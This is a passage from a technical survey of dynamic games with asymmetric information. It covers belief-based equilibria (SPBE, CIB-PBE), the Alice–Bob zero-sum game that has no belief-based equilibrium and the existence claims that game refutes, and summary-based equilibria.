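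Vasal and colleagues solved the public-good game numerically for discount factors δ = 0, 0.5 and 0.95. At δ = 0 only the current period counts, and play is the same as in the last period of the two-period game. As δ rises, low-cost players abstain under a wider range of public beliefs, hoping to pass for high-cost players and make the other player contribute. High-cost players sometimes contribute when the public belief is that their own cost is low and the other player's is high. Vasal and colleagues interpret this as coordination, because contributing loses 0.2 now but a later free ride is worth 1.

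At δ = 0.95, the players learned each other's costs within a few periods for almost all starting beliefs, even incorrect ones.

Vasal and colleagues also report that equilibrium payoffs at δ = 0.95 are nearly as high as possible. They compare these payoffs with what two players with the same cost c could get in one period. Players who took turns perfectly would average 1 − c/2, while players who randomized independently could get at most (1 − c/2)².

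| Player's cost | Independent randomization | Reported equilibrium range, per period | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 to 0.395 | 0.4 |

These ranges can't cover all public beliefs, though they are supposed to. If everyone is certain that both costs are high, no action can change the belief, so contributing has no future benefit. Nobody contributes, and both players get 0. If everyone is certain that player 1's cost is high and player 2's is low, player 2 contributes in every period and player 1 gets 1. Since the players usually become nearly certain of each other's costs, these cases can't be dismissed as rare. The simulations are better evidence about how players signal than about how efficient the outcome is.

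### How SPBE differs from CIB-PBE

Both concepts rest on the argument that, once the update rule is fixed, a player whose rivals use belief-based strategies has a best response that is also belief-based. The models differ slightly in that Ouyang and colleagues also allow a public state and noisy public signals about the players' types.

CIB-PBE and SPBE differ in construction mainly in how they set beliefs after a surprise. CIB-PBE leaves these beliefs partly open, so the analyst has to choose an update rule along with the prescriptions. In SPBE, a formula determines the belief after every action, so the analyst only has to find the prescriptions. This makes the search smaller but can exclude equilibria. In beer–quiche, both pooling equilibria are CIB-PBE, since the receiver may become suspicious of an unexpected breakfast. With either concept, the analyst can't be sure in advance that a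 solution exists.

### Correlated types

So far, each player's type has given her no information about anyone else's, but in many settings it would. For example, a firm with high costs may suspect that its rivals, who buy the same materials, have high costs too.

Vasal extends SPBE to types that are correlated but never change. The public belief is now a joint distribution over all the types, and each player conditions it on her own:

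P(x⁻ⁱ | public history, xⁱ) = πₜ(x⁻ⁱ | xⁱ).

The backward and forward passes are otherwise the same. However, the conditional probability is undefined if the public belief assigns zero probability to a player's actual type. This can easily happen after a deviation, for example if a low-cost player abstains when everyone expects low-cost players to contribute. The analyst then needs something more, such as a separate public belief for each player, which Ouyang and colleagues later used in games with hidden actions.

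Vasal expects the method to fail if correlated types also change over time. Player 1's type is then evidence about player 2's, so her belief about player 2 is private. Player 2 has to form a belief about that belief to predict player 1, player 1 has to form a belief about player 2's belief about her belief, and so on without end. Vasal left open whether some special structure could avoid this regress.

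### Beliefs about beliefs

*Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2025) describes one such structure. A hidden state V stays fixed, and each player gets a new private reading of it every period. All actions are public. Given V and the past actions, the players' readings are independent. One example is a computer network that is either secure or not. A user's reading of its security is wrong with probability 0.1 if the user requests access and 0.4 if the user stays idle.

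Write ξⁱ for player i's private belief about V. She needs to predict player j's action, which depends on ξʲ. The public can't observe ξʲ, but it can work out how likely each value of ξʲ would be if V were v. Call this public quantity πʲ(ξʲ | v). Player i's belief about player j's belief is then

P(ξʲ | player i's information) = Σᵥ πʲ(ξʲ | v) ξⁱ(v).

Suppose the network is secure with probability 1/2 and each user has had one reading, wrong with probability 0.1. A user who reads "secure" believes the network is secure with probability 0.9. The probability that the other user also holds a belief of 0.9 is, from her point of view,

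0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she had read "not secure", it would be 0.18. The other user doesn't know which reading she had, but he knows the formula. Once he has a belief about ξⁱ, he also has a belief about what she thinks of his belief. Every later step follows in the same way, so the players only need to track their private beliefs about V and the public conditional distributions.

A player's strategy in this kind of SPBE depends on ξⁱ and the public distributions, and the backward equation has the same form as before. The update of ξⁱ uses the other players' prescriptions but not her own, so her private belief about V stays correct even if she deviates. The other players treat an unexpected action as uninformative.

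The structure avoids the infinite regress, but the public quantity is now a distribution over beliefs for each possible state. Solving a fixed-point equation for every such distribution is rarely practical.

### Signaling with linear strategies

Gaussian variables make the problem manageable again. Vasal and Anastasopoulos earlier extended SPBE to linear-Gaussian games with independent types, and gave conditions under which there is an equilibrium where actions are linear in types. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos do the same for private readings of a common state. If strategies are linear, each private belief is Gaussian, and so is the public belief about a player's estimate, whose mean is linear in V.

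In the linear-Gaussian games with strategy-independent beliefs, the analyst could compute the covariances before looking for strategies. Here the covariances depend on how strongly players react to their estimates, so she has to find them together with the strategies. She can still do this before play begins, because the covariances don't depend on the actions that occur. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos guess the strategies, compute the covariances forward in time, recompute the strategies backward, and repeat until the values stop changing. Since any action is possible under Gaussian beliefs, nobody detects a deviation, and the analyst needs no rule for off-path beliefs.

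In their numerical example, two partners choose how much effort to put into a project with an unknown attribute V, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each gets a reading of V every period with an error variance of 1. Player 1's reward is

a¹V + a¹a²/2 − (a¹)²,

and player 2's is the same with the roles reversed. Each wants her effort to match V, and each gains if their efforts go in the same direction.

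If they play once, a player's estimate e is half her reading, and she expects her partner's estimate to be e/2. If both choose effort ke, the best response condition is

1 + k/4 − 2k = 0,

so k = 4/7, or about 0.57. With two periods, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos find that k rises to 0.672 in the first. The reason is that a player's first effort affects what her partner believes in the second. Working through the second period gives the condition

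1 + k/4 − 2k + 16/(135k) = 0.

The last term is the benefit of influencing the partner. It contains 1/k because the partner infers the estimate by dividing the observed effort by the k she expects. Each player therefore exaggerates to try to make her partner work harder in the same direction. In equilibrium, the partner expects this exaggeration and recovers e exactly.

This is the same issue as in the public-good game. If the update used the k that a player actually chose, her partner would always infer e correctly, the last term would disappear, and k would be 4/7 again. An ordinary dynamic program would miss the exaggeration.

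In the second period k falls to 0.533. The players have learned each other's first estimates, so each relies partly on public information to predict the other. Over ten periods, the coefficient on the private estimate falls towards 0.5 as public information accumulates.

### Recent work on private beliefs

Two papers from 2026 deal with beliefs about beliefs in zero-sum games. One of them, *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight*, avoids a regress of such beliefs by having only one uninformed player. Two players decide when to end the game, and player 1 observes some relevant information that player 2 does not. With symmetric information, their stopping rules could depend on the current state alone. Here the state also has to include player 2's belief, and the paper defines a version of PBE for this case on the grounds that no existing definition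 applies.

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* instead avoids the regress by assuming that each player expects the other's estimate of the state to equal her own. The state changes, both players get private readings of it, and neither sees the other's actions, so the method for a fixed state and public actions doesn't apply. The algorithm alternates between a forward pass that computes the estimates and a backward pass that computes the strategies.

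The paper calls the result an approximate PBE and supports the assumption with numerical evidence that simple beliefs can closely approximate more complicated ones. How much the assumption matters depends on the game. In the one-period effort game, a player should expect her partner's estimate to be half her own. If she expected it to be equal, the condition would become 1 + k/2 − 2k = 0, and k would rise from 4/7 to 2/3. The players would choose the same k if both knew V exactly.

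## A zero-sum game with no equilibrium in belief-based strategies

The algorithms for CIB-PBE and SPBE work only if each period's fixed-point problem has a solution. The beer–quiche game has no SPBE, but it has CIB-PBE, which allow more beliefs after a surprise. Tang and colleagues give a game where allowing more beliefs doesn't help. Its only equilibrium gives every action positive probability, so no action is a surprise, and this equilibrium isn't belief-based.

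### Alice, Bob and a hidden sign

Alice sees a sign x₁, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and chooses an action a, also +1 or −1. The new state is the product x₂ = x₁a, so it is +1 if her action matches the sign and −1 if it doesn't. Bob sees the action but not the sign or the new state, and then chooses Up or Down.

Alice gets a bonus c for choosing +1, where c is between 0 and 1/3. In the second period she gets the amount in the table.

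| New state | Bob chooses Up | Bob chooses Down |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (action matched the sign) | 2 | 0 |
| −1 (action didn't match) | 0 | 1 |

Bob loses whatever Alice gets, so the game is zero-sum. Each player maximizes their own expected total reward. Bob would like to choose Down when Alice has matched the sign and Up when she hasn't.

Write m₋ for the probability that Alice matches the sign when it is −1, and m₊ for the probability that she matches it when it is +1. In terms of her prescription, these are γ(−1 | −1) and γ(+1 | +1). Bob's belief that the new state is +1 is then

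π₋ = m₋ / (m₋ + 1 − m₊) after action −1,

π₊ = m₊ / (m₊ + 1 − m₋) after action +1.

### The only equilibrium

If Bob thinks the new state is +1 with probability π, he expects to lose 2π by choosing Up and 1 − π by choosing Down. He picks the smaller loss, so Alice expects min(2π, 1 − π). This is largest at π = 1/3, where she expects 2/3 and Bob is indifferent.

Suppose Bob knows Alice's probabilities and replies as well as he can. Weighting each belief by the probability of the action that leads to it gives Alice an expected total of

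J = ½ [ c(1 − m₋ + m₊) + min(2m₋, 1 − m₊) + min(2m₊, 1 − m₋) ].

| Alice's strategy | Belief after −1 | Belief after +1 | Her total | Her total if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 1 | 1 | c/2 | 0.05 |
| Never match | 0 | 0 | c/2 | 0.05 |
| Always choose −1 | 1/2 | undefined | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Always choose +1 | undefined | 1/2 | 1/2 + c | 0.6 |
| Match with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 + c/2 | 0.717 |

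Tang and colleagues show that the last strategy is the best by comparing J at the corners of the regions where it is linear. There is also a shorter proof. The smaller of two numbers is never more than a weighted average of them, so

min(2m₋, 1 − m₊) ≤ (1/3 + c)·2m₋ + (2/3 − c)(1 − m₊),

min(2m₊, 1 − m₋) ≤ (1/3 − c)·2m₊ + (2/3 + c)(1 − m₋).

Substituting these into J cancels all the terms with m₋ and m₊ and leaves J ≤ 2/3 + c/2. All four weights are positive because c < 1/3, so J equals 2/3 + c/2 only if the two numbers in each minimum are equal. This gives 2m₋ = 1 − m₊ and 2m₊ = 1 − m₋, whose only solution is m₋ = m₊ = 1/3. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player uses a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, so Alice must use these probabilities in every equilibrium.

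Bob's strategy has to make her willing to randomize. Let b₋ and b₊ be his probabilities of choosing Up after −1 and after +1. Alice is indifferent between her actions if

2b₋ = c + 1 − b₊ when the sign is −1,

c + 2b₊ = 1 − b₋ when the sign is +1.

The left side of each equation is her payoff from matching the sign and the right side is her payoff from not matching it. The only solution is

b₋ = 1/3 + c, b₊ = 1/3 − c.

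These are the weights used in the proof, so Bob's strategy limits Alice's expected payoff to 2/3 + c/2 whatever she does. When c = 0.1, Bob chooses Up with probability 13/30 after −1 and 7/30 after +1.

Bob has to reply differently to the two actions because the bonus favours +1 whichever sign Alice has seen. If he chose Up with probability 1/3 after either action, Alice would be indifferent without the bonus, so with the bonus she would always choose +1. Raising b₋ by c and lowering b₊ by c makes −1 more attractive by exactly c for either sign.

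### Where belief-based strategies fail

When Alice matches with probability 1/3, Bob's belief is 1/3 after either action, so a belief-based strategy must prescribe the same probability b of choosing Up in both cases. Alice is indifferent only if b is (1 + c)/3 when the sign is −1 and (1 − c)/3 when it is +1. These values differ for every positive c, so no equilibrium is belief-based.

Solving the game backward yields no prescription consistent with the beliefs that prescription produces. Bob chooses Up at beliefs below 1/3 and Down at beliefs above 1/3, which gives four initial cases.

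| Assumed belief after −1 | Assumed belief after +1 | Alice's best response | Beliefs that follow from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1/3 | Always match | 1 and 1 |
| Above 1/3 | Above 1/3 | Never match | 0 and 0 |
| Below 1/3 | Above 1/3 | Always match | 1 and 1 |
| Above 1/3 | Below 1/3 | Always choose +1 | undefined and 1/2 |

In each row, the resulting beliefs contradict the assumption. If exactly one belief is 1/3, no choice of Bob's reply at that belief removes the contradiction. If both beliefs are 1/3, no single reply by Bob can make Alice indifferent for both signs.

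CIB-PBE also lets strategies depend on the signaling-free belief, which accounts for the effects of actions but does not use them as evidence. This doesn't help here because the sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the signaling-free probability that the new state is +1 is 1/2 after either action.

Without the bonus there is a belief-based equilibrium, because Bob can choose Up with probability 1/3 after both actions. Any positive bonus, however small, eliminates it, while the equilibrium that uses an irrelevant past event changes smoothly with the bonus. This counts against one argument for belief-based equilibria. Tavafoghi and colleagues consider them more robust than equilibria that use irrelevant past events, because players would have to agree in advance on how to use those events, and such agreements are sensitive to details of the game.

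### Letting Bob remember the action

The game does have an equilibrium if Bob's strategy may depend directly on Alice's action, which he observes. He then chooses Up with probability 1/3 + c after −1 and 1/3 − c after +1. Both replies are optimal because he is indifferent at a belief of 1/3.

*Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* explains the failure by distinguishing finding a best response from sustaining an equilibrium. Bob can find a best response knowing only his belief. But he has many best responses, and an equilibrium requires one that makes Alice willing to randomize as expected. To choose it, he needs to know which action she took, even though that action no longer affects anyone's payoff. In the binary game with delayed sharing, players could use an irrelevant past state to reach an additional equilibrium, but they also had an equilibrium without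 it, whereas Alice and Bob have none without the irrelevant information.

The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the belief. CIB-PBE and SPBE use a belief about each player's current type. Alice remembers the old sign as well, so the analyst could use a belief about the pair (x₁, x₂). In equilibrium, Bob's beliefs about this pair are different after the two actions:

| Alice's action | Pair with probability 1/3 | Pair with probability 2/3 |
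|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) |
| +1 | (+1, +1) | (−1, −1) |

A strategy based on these larger beliefs could prescribe both of Bob's replies. But Alice's type would then include her past types. In a long game, that would bring back much of the growth in information that belief-based strategies are meant to avoid.

Another way is to record the last action in the public state. In the model of Ouyang and colleagues, strategies may use a public state alongside the belief, and that state may depend on past actions. If it included Alice's action, the equilibrium would count as a CIB-PBE. Whether a game has a CIB-PBE can therefore depend on how the analyst describes the game, even if the players' information, actions and payoffs are the same.

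Adding recent actions doesn't work in every game. The equilibrium concept in *Dynamic Games among Teams* already lets strategies use the latest actions, but the paper gives an earlier version of the Alice–Bob game that has no such equilibrium. In that version, an extra period in which nobody acts separates Alice's move from Bob's, so her action is no longer among the latest ones when Bob moves, and his strategy can't use it. If strategies can use older actions, adding more empty periods has the same effect. The paper leaves open the minimum extra information needed to guarantee an equilibrium.

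Telling Bob the sign before he moves would also help, but it would change the game. He would know the new state and always choose the reply that gives Alice nothing, so she would choose +1 for the bonus. Her expected total would fall from 2/3 + c/2 to c.

### Larger bonuses and nearly equal beliefs

A bonus above 1/3 leads to a different equilibrium, in which Alice always chooses +1. Bob's belief after +1 is then 1/2, so he chooses Down. If c is also below 1, he has to deter her from choosing −1, which he can do by choosing Up with probability 2/3 after that action. He is willing to randomize only if his belief after −1 is 1/3.

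Under CIB-PBE, Bob may hold this belief, since nobody expected −1 and both states are possible. The two beliefs differ, so a belief-based strategy can prescribe different replies, and the game has a CIB-PBE. It has no SPBE, because the SPBE formula sets the belief after −1 to 1/2, so Bob chooses Down after that action too. With a sign of +1, Alice could then get 1 by choosing −1, more than the c she gets by choosing +1.

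When the bonus is below 1/3, a slight change in Alice's behaviour almost restores a belief-based equilibrium. For example, when c = 0.1, she can match a sign of −1 with probability 0.331 and a sign of +1 with probability 0.340. Bob's belief is then about 0.334 after −1 and 0.337 after +1. Because these beliefs differ, a belief-based strategy can prescribe Up with probability 13/30 at the first and 7/30 at the second.

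Alice is still indifferent between her actions. Down is now slightly better for Bob than Up, but he would gain less than 0.003 by switching. Moving Alice's probabilities closer to 1/3 makes this gain arbitrarily small. So the game has approximate equilibria in belief-based strategies, at any level of precision, but no exact one.

According to *Dynamic Games among Teams*, Maskin and Tirole studied games with public actions and fixed private types, and had already given an example with no equilibrium in strategies that use only a summary of the history. They proposed using the limits of approximate equilibria instead. In the Alice–Bob game, the limit is the equilibrium in which Bob remembers the action, so the limit of belief-based strategies need not be belief-based.

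### The existence claims

Researchers have made several claims about when belief-based equilibria exist. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that their general model always has a CIB-PBE, and proved it for a special class of games. Vasal (2020) states a theorem in *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* that an SPBE always exists. Tavafoghi and colleagues state an existence theorem for all finite zero-sum games.

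| Claim | Main assumptions | Does the Alice–Bob game meet them? | Can the claim stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, conjecture | Independent types, public actions | Yes | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues, special class | Actions don't affect types, and a player's own type doesn't affect her payoff | No, it violates both | Yes |
| Vasal | Independent types, public actions | Yes | No |
| Tavafoghi and colleagues, zero-sum games | Any private observations are possible after any actions | Yes, with a little noise added | No, if the belief covers only current types |
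| *Dynamic Games among Teams*, two classes | No two-way dependence that involves a hidden state, or the same conditions as the special class | No | Yes |

In 2015, Ouyang and colleagues expected an equilibrium to exist despite the jumps in the channel game's values. They reduced the question to whether some PBE prescribes the same behaviour after any two public histories that lead to the same belief, which would guarantee that a CIB-PBE exists. They conjectured that there is always at least one such PBE.

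The Alice–Bob game fits their model. Only Alice has a private type, Bob sees all her actions, and there are finitely many types and actions. The game's only PBE violates the condition, because the histories −1 and +1 lead to the same belief but different replies. Tang and colleagues and *Dynamic Games among Teams* both conclude that the conjecture is false.

The result that Ouyang and colleagues did prove, for a special class of games, is unaffected. They construct an equilibrium in which all players ignore their private information. A player loses nothing by ignoring hers because her own type affects neither her payoff nor, through her actions, how the types evolve. Since nobody's action depends on a type, the signaling-free belief is correct, and no one can influence the others by starting to signal. The class includes games with messages that do not directly affect payoffs, and in those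 games the messages convey no information in this equilibrium.

Alice's action determines the new state, and her second-period payoff depends on that state. If she ignored the sign and always chose +1, Bob would choose Down after +1. She would then want to choose −1 when the sign is +1, unless Bob's reply to −1 deterred her. For c below 1/3, any reply that deterred her would make her want to choose −1 when the sign is −1.

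*Dynamic Games among Teams* proves that equilibria in belief-based strategies exist for two classes of games. The first extends Ouyang and colleagues' special class from individuals to teams. In the second, a team with a hidden state can influence other teams, as long as those teams' actions and states don't affect it, even indirectly. Teams can affect each other only if everyone can work out their states after each period. A team with a hidden state therefore has no reason to signal it, because the teams that could use the information can't affect that team.

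Alice and Bob don't fit this second class either. Bob's payoff depends on her hidden state, and hers depends on his reply.

Vasal's theorem can't be right as stated, because the model for SPBE also includes the Alice–Bob game. Vasal first requires players to choose every action with at least a small probability ε, so Bayes' rule always applies. He then looks for an equilibrium among strategy profiles that prescribe the same behaviour after histories with the same belief, and lets ε go to zero.

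The argument requires the set of these profiles to be closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The approximate equilibria above show that it isn't. In each of them, Bob's two beliefs differ slightly and his replies differ by 2c, which the definition allows. In the limit the beliefs are equal, but the replies still differ by 2c, so the limit is outside the set.

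In the proof, this set is built from profiles where the two beliefs differ and profiles where the behaviour is the same. Vasal shows that the profiles with equal beliefs form a closed set, but the construction uses the profiles with unequal beliefs, which don't form one.

The fixed-point theorem he uses also requires a convex set, so the average of two profiles in the set must be in the set too. Suppose Bob chooses Up after −1 and Down after +1. If Alice's probabilities (m₋, m₊) are (0.3, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.3), Bob's beliefs after her two actions differ, so both profiles are allowed. Their average has probabilities (0.35, 0.35), which makes Bob's belief 0.35 after either action, so it is not allowed.

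For the same reason, the equation in the backward pass has no solution at the first period of the Alice–Bob game. This contradicts Vasal's further conclusion that the equation always has a solution.

Tavafoghi and colleagues state a theorem that every finite zero-sum game in their model has a belief-based equilibrium and that backward induction can find it. Vasal cites Tavafoghi's 2017 thesis for existence in zero-sum games.

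The Alice–Bob game violates one of the paper's formal assumptions, that every sequence of private observations is possible after any actions. If Alice chooses +1, she can't see the sign change. The paper notes that this assumption can be relaxed when actions are public, but a small change to the game makes that unnecessary. Suppose the new state comes out with the wrong sign with probability δ, where δ is less than 1/3. Every sequence of states is then possible. The only equilibrium has Alice matching with probability

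(1 − 3δ) / (3 − 6δ),

which is about 0.330 if δ = 0.01. Bob's belief about the new state is again 1/3 after either action, and his probabilities of choosing Up are still 1/3 + c and 1/3 − c. The game now meets all the stated assumptions and still has no belief-based equilibrium, at least if Alice's type is the current state. That is the type Tavafoghi and colleagues themselves use for games where one player sees the state and the other sees only actions.

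The error in the proof is to confuse the game's value averaged over a player's types with its value for each type. The proof cites a theorem that the value of a zero-sum game with private information is continuous in the players' common prior. That theorem is about the average, but backward induction also needs the value for each type. In the second period of the Alice–Bob game without noise, these values are as follows.

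| Belief that the state is +1 | Bob's reply | Alice's value in state +1 | Alice's value in state −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π below 1/3 | Up | 2 | 0 | 2π |
| π = 1/3 | Up with probability b | 2b | 1 − b | 2/3 |
| π above 1/3 | Down | 0 | 1 | 1 − π |

The average passes smoothly through 2/3, but the values for the two states jump. No choice of b closes either gap. Alice already knows what the new state will be when she chooses her action, so her incentives depend on the values that jump.

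All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so players can't use irrelevant information to reach better ones. This also gave Tavafoghi and colleagues an informal reason to expect an equilibrium in belief-based strategies to exist. But Bob needs such information to keep Alice from deviating from the game's only equilibrium.

Another existence result in the same paper, for games where the belief update doesn't depend on strategies, is unaffected. But one of the paper's examples of such games doesn't meet that condition. In that example, only the uninformed player controls the state, and both players see all actions. This allows the state to be a bit that never changes. How much the informed player's actions reveal about the bit would then depend on her strategy, as in the High/Low game. Existence in such games needs another proof.

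### A value for each public belief

The average in the last table is still useful. In any finite zero-sum game, an analyst can take a public belief π as the prior over the players' types and find the value of the rest of the game. By the minimax theorem, the highest payoff Alice can guarantee herself equals the lowest payoff Bob can hold her to. This value is therefore the same whichever equilibrium the players use, and it exists even if the original game has no belief-based equilibrium.

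In the Alice–Bob game, the second-period value is

W₂(π) = min(2π, 1 − π),

and one step of backward induction gives

W₁ = max E[ c·1{a = +1} + W₂(F₁(π₁, γ, a)) ] = 2/3 + c/2,

where the maximum is over Alice's prescriptions γ. This is the correct value of the whole game. The calculation lets Bob reply as if he knew her prescription, which gives the most she can guarantee herself. It also finds her equilibrium strategy, since only one prescription attains the maximum.

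The calculation doesn't determine Bob's strategy. At a belief of 1/3, every reply gives the same W₂, so the value function doesn't single out 1/3 + c after one action and 1/3 − c after the other. Bob's choice still matters a great deal if Alice can exploit it.

| Bob's reply after either action | Alice's best response | Her total | Her total if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Down | Never match | 1 + c/2 | 1.05 |
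| Always Up | Always match | 2 + c/2 | 2.05 |
| Up with probability 1/3 | Always choose +1 | 2/3 + c | 0.767 |
| Up with probability (1 − c)/3 | Always choose +1 | 2/3 + 5c/6 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the best Bob can do with a single reply. He loses c/3 more than the value of the game because he forgets Alice's action.

Bob's problem is worse than the one Sokota and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors, where the later player needed the right mixture at a single belief. Bob needs two different mixtures at the same belief, so even a perfect choice of reply for each belief wouldn't be enough.

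A bonus for randomizing, similar to theirs, separates the two beliefs. Suppose Bob also receives

−τ [ b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b) ],

where τ is small and positive, and Alice's payoffs stay the same. He now has exactly one best reply at each belief. For him to choose Up with probability b, his belief has to be

π = 1/3 + (τ/3) ln((1 − b)/b).

Alice is still indifferent only if b₋ = 1/3 + c and b₊ = 1/3 − c, so Bob must hold a slightly higher belief after +1 than after −1. With c = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the beliefs are 0.334 and 0.337, and Alice produces them by matching with probabilities 0.331 and 0.340. The approximate equilibrium above has these same numbers, and it is an exact belief-based equilibrium of the game with the bonus.

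As τ falls to zero, both beliefs approach 1/3 and Bob's replies remain 2c apart. A computer could find the equilibrium of the original game by following this sequence, but it would have to store Bob's reply to each action, because at the limit his belief is the same after each action.

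## Summaries of history that do not refer to strategies

In the Alice–Bob game, Bob has to reply differently to two histories that lead to the same belief. The players' strategies affect which histories lead to the same belief. Tang and colleagues instead study summaries that an analyst can choose before looking for strategies, such as the latest action, the current state or the number of times a player has contributed.

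Player i's history Hₜⁱ is everything she has seen and done by period t, and Kₜⁱ is her summary of it. She computes each new summary from the old one and her latest information, using a rule that is the same under every strategy profile. Her beliefs may still depend on strategies. In the beer–quiche game, for example, the receiver's summary can be the sender's breakfast, but what he infers from it depends on how he thinks each type chooses.

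The games are finite, and players maximize expected total reward. In a summary-based equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy, even one that uses her full history. Tang and colleagues ask when such equilibria exist and when they give the same payoffs as unrestricted equilibria.

### Summaries that guarantee an equilibrium

Summaries are mutually sufficient if no player needs more than her own summary when the others use only theirs. Formally, for any summary-based strategies of the other players,

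P(Kₜ₊₁ⁱ | Hₜⁱ, aₜⁱ) = P(Kₜ₊₁ⁱ | Kₜⁱ, aₜⁱ),

E[uₜⁱ | Hₜⁱ, aₜⁱ] = E[uₜⁱ | Kₜⁱ, aₜⁱ],

whatever strategy player i has used so far. The right-hand sides may depend on the others' strategies but not on hers. Player i then faces a Markov decision problem with her summary as the state, so she has a best response that uses nothing else. A simple test is whether her summary predicts the current state and the others' summaries as well as her full history does.

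Tang and colleagues prove that if summaries are mutually sufficient, there is a Nash equilibrium in summary-based strategies. They first require players to choose every action with at least a small probability ε. Bayes' rule then always applies, and the probabilities in each player's decision problem change continuously with the others' strategies. Working backward, each player finds the best lotteries over actions for each summary. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives a profile in which each player's lotteries are best responses to the others'. As ε goes to zero, some sequence of these profiles converges to an equilibrium.

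This argument works because two histories that share a summary under one strategy profile share it under every profile. The set of summary-based profiles is therefore closed and convex. The set of belief-based profiles is not, because two histories can lead to different beliefs along a sequence of profiles but to the same belief in the limit.

The proof uses lotteries for each summary because a player may forget what she did. Suppose she tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to choose 0 in both periods or 1 in both. If her summary omits both the coin toss and her first action, she can't reproduce this by randomizing separately in each period, because her two actions would differ half the time. The usual equivalence between randomizing over whole plans and randomizing at each decision therefore fails.

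The equilibrium in the limit is also a sequential equilibrium. Under the small trembles, the value of each action depends on a player's history only through her summary, and this remains true in the limit. Her summary-based strategy is therefore optimal after every history, including unexpected ones.

### When forgetting loses payoffs

Mutual sufficiency doesn't preserve all equilibrium payoffs. In an example by Tang and colleagues, player 1 either takes 1 from player 2 or takes nothing. Player 2 sees this and then raises or lowers player 1's payoff by 1, without changing his own. Each entry in the table gives player 1's total payoff, then player 2's.

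| Player 2's rule | Player 1 takes 1 | Player 1 takes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Always raise her payoff | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Raise it only if she took nothing | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |

The second rule deters player 1 from taking anything. Player 2 is always indifferent when he moves, so the threat is credible and this is a sequential equilibrium.

Suppose player 2's summary is empty and player 1's contains everything. These summaries are mutually sufficient, because remembering what player 1 did can't raise player 2's payoff once he has to move. But without that memory he has to respond the same way whatever she did, so she always takes 1. His total is −1 in every summary-based equilibrium, although he could get 0 by using his memory.

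### Summaries that preserve every payoff

A summary is unilaterally sufficient for player i if it contains all she needs even when the others use their full histories. Tang and colleagues require that, for every strategy profile,

P(Xₜ, Hₜⁱ, Hₜ⁻ⁱ | Kₜⁱ ; g) = A(Hₜⁱ | Kₜⁱ ; gⁱ) · B(Xₜ, Hₜ⁻ⁱ | Kₜⁱ ; g⁻ⁱ),

where −i stands for the other players. The factor B implies that the summary predicts the state and the others' full histories as well as player i's own full history does. The factor A depends only on her own strategy, so whatever her summary leaves out can't tell her anything about how the others play. In the last example, player 2's empty summary fails this test because it leaves out player 1's action, whose probability depends on her strategy.

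If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, summary-based strategies give exactly the same set of Nash equilibrium payoffs as unrestricted ones. The proof treats the information that player i leaves out as a private coin toss. She replaces her strategy with the average

ĝⁱ(a | k) = Σₕ gⁱ(a | h) · A(h | k ; gⁱ),

where the sum is over her histories h with summary k.

For example, suppose costs in the public-good game can change between periods. Player 1's cost is low or high with equal probability in period 1 and stays the same in period 2 with probability 3/4. She abstains in period 1 whatever her cost, and contributes in period 2 only if her cost was low in both periods. If her cost is low in period 2, it was low in period 1 with probability 3/4. She can therefore forget her period 1 cost and contribute with probability 3/4 whenever her period 2 cost is low.

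The replacement leaves everyone's expected payoff the same, whatever strategies the other players use, because the weights in the average don't depend on those strategies. In particular, it doesn't change what another player would get by deviating, so if nobody could gain by deviating before, nobody can afterwards. The analyst can make the replacement for one player after another until every player's strategy depends only on summaries.

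By contrast, converting an equilibrium to belief-based strategies may not produce another equilibrium. Vasal and colleagues had shown that players can ignore their earlier types and still achieve every payoff profile. Tang and colleagues point out that this left open whether the new strategies were still an equilibrium, and prove that they can be.

Unilateral sufficiency also preserves all sequential equilibrium payoffs. The proof makes the same replacement in each profile with trembles. The other players' decision problems stay the same after every history, and player i's value for each action depends only on her summary. An action that is optimal after one history is therefore optimal after all histories with the same summary, so averaging over these histories never introduces a suboptimal action.

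### A threat that needs two beliefs

The last step can fail under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE), because a player may hold different beliefs after two histories with the same summary. Tang and colleagues show this with a game where two players each privately learn an independent sign, equally likely to be +1 or −1.

In period 1, player 1 can either refrain or take 0.2, which reduces player 2's payoff by 1. Player 2 sees what she does. In period 2, both choose −1, 0 or +1 at the same time. Player 1 loses 1 if they choose the same number. Player 2 gets 1 if he chooses 0 or player 1's sign, and 0 if he chooses the opposite sign. His own sign doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

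To deter player 1 from taking the 0.2, player 2 has to make all three numbers risky for her. If he never chose one of them, she could take the 0.2 and then choose that number safely. If he chooses each with probability 1/3, she expects to lose 1/3, which is more than she gained.

But no single belief would make player 2 willing to choose all three. He always gets 1 from choosing 0. He gets as much from choosing +1 or −1 only if he is certain that player 1's sign matches his choice.

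Under weak PBE, he can avoid this by using his own sign. After an unexpected theft, he becomes certain that player 1's sign is the same as his. He then chooses that sign with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Since player 1 doesn't know his sign, she expects each number with probability 1/3. She therefore refrains, and he chooses 0. Her total is 0 and his is 1.

Player 2's sign is independent of everything else, so a summary that leaves it out in period 2 is unilaterally sufficient. But with that summary, player 2 has only one belief after a theft and is willing to choose at most two of the three numbers. In every weak PBE based on the summary, player 1 takes the 0.2 and avoids any loss. Her total is 0.2, and player 2's is at most 0.

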